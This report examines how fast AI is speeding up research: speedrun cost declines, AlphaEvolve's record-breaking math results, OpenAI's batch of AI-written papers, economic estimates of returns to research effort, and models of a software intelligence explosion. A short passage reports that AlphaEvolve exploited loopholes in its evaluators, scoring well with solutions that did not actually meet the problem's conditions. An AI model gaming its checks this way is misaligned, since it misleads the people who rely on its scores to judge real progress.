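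These limits apply to the speed of a given calculation, but researchers can also find ways to do less calculation. Brunborg's lookup table let the network reach the target with much less training, rather than getting 83 per cent more out of the chips.

### Why GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper

Willison (2026) reproduces Karpathy's estimate of how far the cost of matching the largest GPT-2 has fallen. In 2019 OpenAI trained it for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 units, at $8 an hour each, for about $43,000. In January 2026 nanochat beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours on eight H100s, for $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Karpathy notes that many of the latest improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, so at least some of the speedrun's tricks work outside the contest.

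Byrnes offers a rough breakdown. The third column gives each factor's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 | 33% | Probably, but nobody knows where |
| Cheaper computing | 6 | 28% | Only distant physical limits |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% | Unknown, with no proved lower bound |
| Tuning for the machine | 2.5 | 14% | Full utilisation and one-bit numbers |

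These figures are guesses chosen to be plausible together. Rental prices support the hardware figure well. In 2019, $8 an hour rented a unit with a peak of 420 trillion operations per second. Karpathy's 2026 price works out at $3 an hour for a peak of 989 trillion, so a dollar bought about six times as much peak computing as in 2019.

The large share attributed to data is plausible because the target is a set of test questions rather than the prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat uses a collection filtered for educational value. The large share also fits Patel and Han's results for small models.

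Cunningham and colleagues give a similar total but explain it very differently. They estimate that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and they attribute all of it to algorithmic progress. Their figure isn't strictly comparable with Karpathy's, because his target is test scores rather than loss. Still, the attribution matters a great deal for forecasts. On Byrnes's accounting, learning algorithms improved by only about 26 per cent a year, while a 700-fold gain over seven years is about 155 per cent a year.

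Another 600-fold fall would cut the cost to about 12 cents. With 8- or 16-bit numbers, tuning could contribute at most a factor of four, so the other three sources together would have to provide a factor of at least 150.

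## What happens when AI systems work on hundreds of problems at once

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a lot of effort went into one problem. AI systems can now work on hundreds of problems at once, including many that few people have tried, which helps test why progress on them had stopped. If researchers had neglected a problem, new effort should improve the best known result fairly soon. When an AI system fails to improve it, though, the result may already be at or near the optimum, or the problem may be too hard for that system.

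### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The system improves computer programs by trial and error. A language model proposes changes, and separate code scores the results. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues explain the idea in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) using a network puzzle, in which the task is to connect 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a loop of three or four links.

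The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and gives it a score. In the network puzzle, the score could be the number of links minus a penalty for each forbidden loop. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks some of the best programs so far.
2. A language model rewrites parts of them, guided by the description and any advice from the user.
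3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
4. The best of them join the collection, and the cycle starts again.

The collection of programs could easily fill up with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to software for computing on encrypted data, describes two ways to preserve variety. The system can keep several separate populations, or save good programs of different lengths and levels of complexity.

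A simpler search would add and remove links at random and keep any change that raises the score, but it often gets stuck. The puzzle's 50 points have 1,225 possible links, so there are 2¹²²⁵ possible networks. The best network is regular enough that a short program can generate it, so searching among programs makes regular solutions easier to find.

Each call to a language model is slow and expensive, so for most problems Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that do the searching themselves. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and can test millions of candidates. The programs that succeed early on tend to search broadly, while later ones make fine adjustments.

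DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, rewrote at most 10 to 20 lines of code and used millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

### How often it beat the record

DeepMind reported results for two groups of problems in May 2025, and Georgiev and colleagues followed with 67 problems in November.

| Problems | Beat the best known result | Matched it | Fell short |
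|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 in mathematics (May) | About 20% | About 75% | About 5% |
| 54 sizes of matrix multiplication (May) | 14 | 38 | 2 |
| 67 in mathematics (November) | Several | Most | Some |

The best-known result from May was a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. Used repeatedly on larger matrices, the new method lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792, still far above the 2.25 that OpenAI's system reached in 2026.

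Google also tried AlphaEvolve on its own software, which its engineers had already tuned heavily. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also made one kernel 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent.

Some of the mathematical improvements were also very small. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. In one version, the points are chosen from a cube with p points along each edge, where p is a prime number, and a line that leaves the cube re-enters on the opposite side. For p = 101, AlphaEvolve's construction uses 266,501 of the 1,030,301 points. The formula for the best earlier construction has the same two leading terms, so AlphaEvolve improved only the small remainder,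 which the earlier work hadn't focused on. Mathematicians have proved that any such set needs at least about 260,145 points, so the new result can't be improved by more than 2.4 per cent.

Another problem has a much wider gap between the best known result and the proved limit. Suppose we draw two numbers independently from the same distribution over an interval of length ½. Their sum lies in an interval of length 1, so its probability density must be at least 1 somewhere. The aim is to choose the distribution that makes the highest density as low as possible. An early solution gives π/2, or about 1.571, which at least one mathematician thought was optimal. Numerical searches later reached 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve lowered this to 1.5053. The proved lower bound is 1.28, so AlphaEvolve closed only 2 per cent of the remaining gap, and the true minimum could be anywhere from 1.28 to 1.5053.

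### Why a matched record may still have room

If AlphaEvolve matches a record but can't beat it, that is some evidence that the record is optimal. The evidence is stronger when the system is better at finding improvements that exist.

| Chance of beating a record that can be beaten | Chance that a matched record is optimal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |

Nobody knows which row applies to AlphaEvolve. It rarely fell short of published records, but this may overstate its ability, since the published solutions may have been in the language model's training data. In the four-dimensional Kakeya problem, AlphaEvolve produced almost the same construction as one in the literature, although Georgiev and colleagues hadn't given it the paper.

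An experiment by Georgiev and colleagues shows that AlphaEvolve can level off far from the best possible result. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a q-by-q grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without any hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, without explaining how. It immediately found much better constructions and eventually reached that number. If q is 10,201, the square of 101, this is about a million points instead of 94,000, ignoring constant factors. Anyone who saw only the first run could easily have mistaken its result for the limit.

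People and other AI systems have since beaten several of AlphaEvolve's records. One problem is to find how many distinct differences two sets of whole numbers can have if they have few distinct sums. The record is expressed as an exponent, which AlphaEvolve raised from 1.1447 to 1.1584 in May 2025. Later that month, Robert Gerbicz raised it by slightly more, to 1.1731. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. EvoX (March 2026) also evolves the search procedure itself. Georgiev and colleagues had recommended a simpler form of this extension.

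Reorganising an AI system's work may also help it solve problems it had previously failed to solve. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) reports solutions to three long-standing problems, including a 2014 conjecture about random triangulations and a 1970 conjecture about plasma in a closed vessel. Earlier runs on the same infrastructure had failed on these two conjectures. The new runs used a workflow that lets the system choose and revise intermediate questions, but other conditions differed too, so the workflow may not fully explain the improvement.

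### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

AlphaEvolve mostly improves a number, such as the size of a set. Many open problems have no such number to improve and require a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them.

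This rate can't be compared directly with AlphaEvolve's 20 per cent. Settling a conjecture is usually a much bigger advance than improving a constant in the third decimal place, and OpenAI's 372 includes partial progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) also reports that the model usually got only one prompt per problem. A second attempt might therefore bring progress on many of the 3,600 or so problems where the model made none.

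A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Three out of 722 is 0.4 per cent, though a day is a short time to find mistakes. The shared construction also shows that the manuscripts aren't independent, so 372 problems is a better measure of the campaign than 722 papers. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November post by the Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

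To interpret these results, readers need to know how many problems were attempted. Suppose one company tries 400 problems and another tries 4,000, and each publishes solutions to 372. The published papers would look much the same, but the first company would have solved 93 per cent of its problems and the second about 9 per cent. If laboratories publish only their successes, readers will overestimate how many problems had stalled for lack of effort. They also won't learn which kinds of problem the systems failed to solve, which is more useful for predicting the next plateau.

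Georgiev and colleagues avoided much of this bias by reporting every problem they tried, even those they tried only briefly. But they mostly chose problems they could turn into a search for a high score, so one can infer little from their success rate about mathematics as a whole, let alone about research problems that have no score.

A list of open problems can also be out of date. At the end of October 2025, a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős listed 685 of 1,105 as open. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe finding published solutions to ten problems that the site hadn't marked as solved, and significant partial results on ten others. Progress on the ten solved problems looked flat only because nobody had connected the solutions with the list. Finding such papers is useful, but counting them as new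 solutions would exaggerate what AI research can do.

### What the problems that moved have in common

Automatic scoring alone is not enough to produce fast progress. It is the most obvious common feature of AlphaEvolve's successes, but all its failures had it too, because the system can't run without an evaluator.

The best evidence that scoring matters comes from changing the score for the same problem. One of the 67 problems is to arrange identical cylinders so that each touches all the others. Counting the cylinders that touch would be a correct score, but it would give no credit for moving two cylinders closer until they touched. Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on the distances between cylinders, and AlphaEvolve found good arrangements faster.

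A program can also score well without solving the problem. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks it only at certain points. A program can then get a high score with a function that is negative between those points. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes like this and had to design their evaluators carefully. Apparent rapid progress may therefore only mean that a system has found a flaw in the evaluator.

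There is usually no way to score how close an incomplete proof is to working, but OpenAI's results show that AI systems can make progress on proofs anyway. A reliable check of the finished proof and a model that can judge which steps are promising may be enough.

Software optimisation has both a reliable check and a gradual score, because anyone can time a program and confirm that its output is correct. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, includes such tasks in its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that publicly available models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best models succeed about half the time on those that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the corresponding figure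 on METR's tests was about one hour.

A better model can also restart progress when people work with it. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both Anthropic models. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This result comes from a single task, and speedups on work that is harder to measure could be quite different.

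Trials are also quick and cheap for most of these problems. If a trial takes 100 seconds and 20 run in parallel, a system can make about 17,000 attempts a day. A laboratory that needs a week to test each new training method, one at a time, can make 52 attempts a year. In Georgiev and colleagues' tests on the problem about adding random numbers, beating the published record with a cheap language model cost a few dollars. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. On the harder Nikodym problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions, so more attempts don't always make up for a weaker model.

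Lack of earlier attention explains many of the successes, but not all. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at finding results that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent enough time looking for. The Kakeya remainder fits this description, and the RSA records are similar, as they were broken once AI agents made it easy to rewrite the software. Matrix multiplication doesn't fit, because researchers had worked on it for over fifty years before OpenAI's result.

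In well-studied problems like that one, progress seems more likely to come from an idea that specialists hadn't applied to them. Fischer noted that algebraic methods broke several long-standing barriers in 2026, and Brunborg used a lookup table, an old technique, in a contest about neural networks. A model trained on papers from many fields might find such connections more easily than a specialist. But AI systems have a weaker record on wholly new ideas. Prime Intellect's agents made no progress on the speedrun when they couldn't use published methods.

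Georgiev and colleagues reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user knew the subject, and that one good suggestion nearly always improved the result. It may therefore have failed to improve some problems because it lacked an expert's hint rather than more computing time.

### Are checkable tasks pulling away from the rest?

If automatic scoring is so important, AI may speed up some kinds of research far more than others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but object that most tests of whether it can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research in their own early tests, expert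 reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that AI is weaker at hard-to-score tasks, but a single round of tests can't show whether the gap is growing. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on these tasks too.

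Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. Todd says AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. Because tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, Todd argues, the usual training methods still work on the harder-to-check ones but take longer. Skills that models learn on checkable tasks also partly carry over. Todd accepts that research taste, creative writing and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than average.

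The gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks can appear to grow even when the delay between them is constant. Suppose the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, and that open-ended tasks are always two years behind checkable ones. If AI can do checkable tasks that take a person 32 hours, it can do open-ended ones that take half an hour. A year later, the figures are 256 hours and 4 hours. The difference has grown from about 32 hours to 252, but the delay is still two years. To find out whether the delay is constant or growing, researchers would need to test AI on both kinds of task repeatedly, which is difficult because human judges of open-ended work often disagree.

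The delay matters less for a well-defined algorithmic problem, which by definition has a measure of success. But for a research aim such as better judgement or more reliable reasoning, somebody first has to find a score that captures it. This can be slow even in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, though Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem.

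## Estimates of how much progress extra research effort buys

AI systems can multiply the number of attempts at a problem, but how much that helps depends on how quickly the returns to research shrink. Economists have tried to measure this by comparing a field's progress with the amount of research that went into it.

### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors, the number of researchers and the productivity of each one. If a technology improves by 5 per cent a year with 100 researchers and still by 5 per cent with 200, research productivity has halved. They found such declines across industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the trend for the density of computer chips to double about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers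 as in the early 1970s. The blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes their figure for the decline, 7 per cent a year, so research productivity halves about every ten years. The finding set off intense debate, but Clancy, who reviews the later work in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds considerable agreement about what the data show.

Research effort can bring very good returns even as research productivity falls. From 1971 to 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that US productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year. On those figures, a doubling of research effort raised productivity by about 21 per cent, a far lower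 return than for chips.

The usual summary of such comparisons is r, the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the Jones model, r is λ/β. If performance and effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of performance divided by the growth rate of effort. That gives about 5 for chips and 0.27 for the US economy.

### Returns in five software fields

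Erdil and colleagues applied more careful statistics to the US data and to five kinds of software. The ranges below cover roughly 90 per cent of the probability.

| Field | Measure of research effort | Efficiency doubles every | Best estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Research spending divided by wages | 49 years | 0.25 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Stockfish (chess) | Tests of proposed changes | 1.6 years | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 |
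| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | Authors of papers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.3–6.9 |

Fast progress doesn't guarantee a high r. Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solvers, but its number of authors also grew by nearly 90 per cent a year, compared with about 9 per cent for SAT.

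The high figure for SAT also depends on a loose assumption. Fichte and colleagues found that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware over twenty years. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and assumed that the efficiency of SAT algorithms also doubled every two years. That implies growth of 41 per cent a year, whereas Grace's competition data showed 5 to 15 per cent. Dividing Grace's rates by the growth rate of the number of authors would give an r of between 0.6 and 1.7.

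Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength and a daily count of tests. Simply dividing the growth rates gives 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. This method is unreliable when growth isn't steady, because it attributes all progress to the growth in effort. For example, a team of constant size that kept making progress would appear to have infinite returns.

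Even the chess estimate depends on how one converts rating points into computing speed. Erdil and colleagues treat a gain of about 99 points in Stockfish's rating as equivalent to a doubling of speed. With the rule of thumb that Grace quoted, 60 points per doubling, r would be about 1.4 instead of 0.83. These estimates fall on either side of 1, the value that matters most for forecasts about AI, so this choice alone could change the conclusion.

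### Why the error bars are so wide

Erdil and colleagues had only one overall rate of progress for each of the four fields where they measured research effort by counting authors. They began with assumptions so loose that r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 37, then used each field's single measurement to narrow the range. The resulting intervals are valid only if the model is right, and one measurement per field can't test the model.

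The US figures cover 66 years, but research effort and productivity rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. Separating the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find requires years in which the two series moved differently. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for this purpose, the US data provide only about as much information as three independent observations. They couldn't rule out that the measured research effort had no influence on US productivity. They could rule this out for Stockfish, though the evidence was weaker than they would have liked.

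Nobody knows whose work to count as research effort, either. Chess programmers may borrow ideas from other fields, as Stockfish's developers did when they adopted neural networks. Bloom and colleagues gave up on measuring the returns to research on lighting because so many kinds of work, from generators to LEDs, had made light cheaper. In a young field, a count of only specialists can also grow far faster than a broader count, which makes r look lower.

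Rapid progress may attract researchers as well as result from their work, because people move into a field when it looks promising. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside event that had changed the amount of effort on chess for an unrelated reason, but found none they could use.

### Would automated research speed itself up?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, use such estimates to examine what would happen if AI systems did all AI research. If doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, research effort doubles whenever efficiency does. When r is above 1, doubling cumulative effort more than doubles efficiency, so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

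They concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Training a new system takes months and many experiments need a lot of compute, but better algorithms could reduce both the training time and the compute needed.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the estimate for computer vision and adjust it step by step:

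| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable researchers | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Further gains come after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to invent methods for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Software is closer to its limits by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

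They allow r to range from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60 per cent. With their central estimate for how well researchers can work in parallel, each doubling takes 37 per cent longer than the last if r is 0.4, 3 per cent less time if r is 1.2, and 14 per cent less if r is 3.6.

The final figure is too close to 1 to support a confident prediction that progress will accelerate. The first adjustment is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 alone would lower the result to about 1.0, and progress would neither speed up nor slow down. Most of the other adjustments also rely on judgement. The calculation suggests that acceleration is possible, but gives little reason to think it much more likely than not.

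### How far AI software might be from its limits

If r starts above 1, how long progress accelerates depends on the distance to the limit. Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the compute needed for expert-level research, so Davidson and Houlden use the human brain as a reference point. They assume the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second and learns for 30 years, or about a billion seconds, which comes to about 10²⁴ operations. If the first AI system able to automate AI research needs 10²⁸ operations, it is 10,000 times less efficient than the brain. They allow for a gap between a hundredfold and a millionfold.

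They then list ways in which software might learn more efficiently than a person:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| More training data for a network of the brain's size | 10–100,000 |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3–10 |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10 |
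| A better learning algorithm | 3–30 |
| Direct communication between copies | 3–10 |

The largest item comes from the Chinchilla recipe, which calls for about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses but, by Davidson and Houlden's count, takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years. If the recipe applied to brains, a smaller network trained on far more data could match a brain while using much less compute. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a quite different rule.

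Multiplied together, the gains range from about 10⁴ to 10¹⁴, but the top of the range is lowered to 10¹⁰ because some items may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and the brain gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The compute available for AI development, adjusted for better algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this total would amount to 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

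Overlap between improvements could reduce the total further. When Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements to a small Transformer, the joint gain was well below the product of the separate gains. Davidson and Houlden note that the gains they expect are much larger than any on record. The largest recorded gain they cite is a hundredfold over three years, for matching GPT-2.

In their model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and acceleration ends. With 11 orders of magnitude to go, that would happen after slightly less than two, although slower progress would continue. If r started at 3.6, acceleration would last for almost eight. A distant limit therefore leads to a long acceleration only if r also starts high.

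Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values for these quantities and for the initial boost from automation, which they put at between 2-fold and 32-fold. They found about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress (the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT) into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting in more than ten. Allowing for the time needed to train new systems changed these figures by only one or two percentage points. They hold compute constant, which is cautious, but warn that earlier systems may already have found the easiest improvements. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't trust its exact numbers.

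### The 15 per cent threshold

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI systems already speed up research enough for progress to accelerate by itself. They measured the systems' ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Tripling training compute has historically raised a model's score by about 7 points, and they assumed that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

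They also estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. Under these assumptions, a threefold gain in efficiency has to make research three times as productive for the pace to hold without more people or chips. Since that gain equals about 7 points, each point has to raise research productivity by roughly 15 per cent. A larger increase per point would produce a self-sustaining acceleration.

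They estimate the actual effect at about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with AI, which works out to about 9 per cent for each of the 16 points, compounded.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. METR (2026) reviewed a similar staff survey in May and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question wording. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point. Research output also rises proportionally less than working speed if the work has to wait for experiments.

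But an average over 16 points may hide a recent increase. Suppose AI doubled the speed of staff over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent, but the figure for the last four would be about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has probably been growing.

The threshold is also uncertain because estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary so much. The table changes only that rate and keeps the other assumptions the same.

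| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Source of the estimate | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 18% |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 15% |
| 10-fold | Ho (2026), including post-training | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9 per cent would already be enough. But the threshold could just as plausibly be higher. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Total research effort may therefore now be more than tripling each year, which would lower r and raise the threshold. The calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than as evidence that acceleration is still some way off.

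### Shortages of compute and data

Better models could also help research less if another input, such as compute, runs short. In 2024 OpenAI spent only about 10 per cent of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other work, so a large number of AI researchers could soon be waiting for chips.

Training compute could also limit progress, since some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further, to 1,000, adds nothing until compute grows.

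They also give a reason to doubt that this limit would hold. Researchers may have found methods that suit large machines because they expected to have larger machines. With a fixed supply of chips, people or AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs.

Data may be easier to increase than compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, while AI systems could help produce more of the tasks used in later training. But a METR study they cite found that AI agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun made improvements cheaply at first, then levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost more at first, at around $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, but their returns fell much more slowly.

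### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at whether progress inside one company has sped up, rather than estimating r. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute and staffing.

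METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the rate was 1.9 times as high, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The drop means either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

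METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If software and compute used to contribute equally to progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, software must now be improving about three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress.

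Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when overall progress is twice as fast as before and AI is a plausible cause. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra judged from the main report that Anthropic had passed the policy's threshold, and noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A few days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

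The acceleration may have happened and still not compound. In the Jones model, tripling research effort immediately triples the rate of improvement if researchers don't duplicate each other's work. If effort then stays constant and r is 2, the rate falls back to its old level by the time efficiency has risen ninefold. A large increase in effort should therefore produce a faster year even if returns are diminishing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That is evidence against a slowdown in the next few months, but only weak evidence about later years.

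### Rising compute and unseen ceilings

Almost all the evidence on returns to research effort in AI comes from years when companies added researchers and chips together. Suppose both triple every year and algorithmic efficiency triples too. The data would fit equally well if researchers accounted for all of the gain, half of it or none. But if AI systems then doubled cumulative research labour while the supply of chips stayed fixed, efficiency would double in the first case, rise by 41 per cent in the second and not change in the third.

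Davidson and Houlden's correction for this problem cuts r by only a quarter. They argue that the number of full-scale experiments a company can run has hardly grown, because the largest training runs have grown along with the supply of chips. Elsewhere they assume that labour accounts for half of software progress. If compute for experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, that assumption would imply cutting r by half, and their final estimate would be about 0.8 instead of 1.2.

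The Stockfish estimate has a related problem because it measures effort by the number of tests, and each test requires enough computing to play thousands of games. So although this is the best-measured return in software, it may reflect the effect of adding experiments more than the effect of adding researchers.

AI companies could resolve much of the uncertainty about how much progress extra research effort produces by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives, such as varying only the amount of AI labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

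No such experiment would show how far away the limit is. Suppose r is 1.4 today and falls steadily to zero at the limit, as in Davidson and Houlden's model. When software was a tenth as efficient, r was 1.54 if the limit is ten orders of magnitude away from today's efficiency, and 1.87 if it is three. Both values are well inside the range for computer vision, 0.8 to 2.4, so we can't distinguish these cases with existing data. Yet with the more distant limit, automated research would keep accelerating until software was about 700 times as efficient as today, while with the nearer one it would start to slow after a sevenfold gain.

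## How fast would a still unexplored line of AI research progress?

Estimating the returns to research requires a record of past effort and results, which an untried line of research lacks. Forecasters therefore argue by analogy with the history of machine learning, the human brain and other technologies. They disagree about how much more research the last stretch before superintelligence would take, where superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Their estimates range from almost none to millions of person-years.

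### Twenty graduate students from 1990

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, claimed in a 2018 discussion of the essay *Brains and backprop* that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could plausibly come close to the 2017 state of the art in about three years, both in learning from labelled examples and in reinforcement learning. They would have a big budget and the computers, software tools and data of 2017, but none of the AI research from the years between. That would take 60 person-years of work, while the whole field took 27 years.

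Christiano didn't expect them to find every trick, and thought they would probably end up a few years behind the best results. If they could also ask one yes-or-no question a month, such as whether a certain approach was worth exploring, he thought they would more likely than not succeed. Thirty-six such answers are enough, in principle, to pick one option out of 69 billion. He admitted that the answers would be a huge advantage, but didn't think they could replace a real theoretical insight.

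He mentioned, as evidence that the ideas come naturally, that he had independently thought of two famous methods while writing about AI safety. They were the algorithm behind AlphaGo Zero and the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes fakes and another tries to spot them. This is only partial support, because having an idea is usually far less work than getting it to run well.

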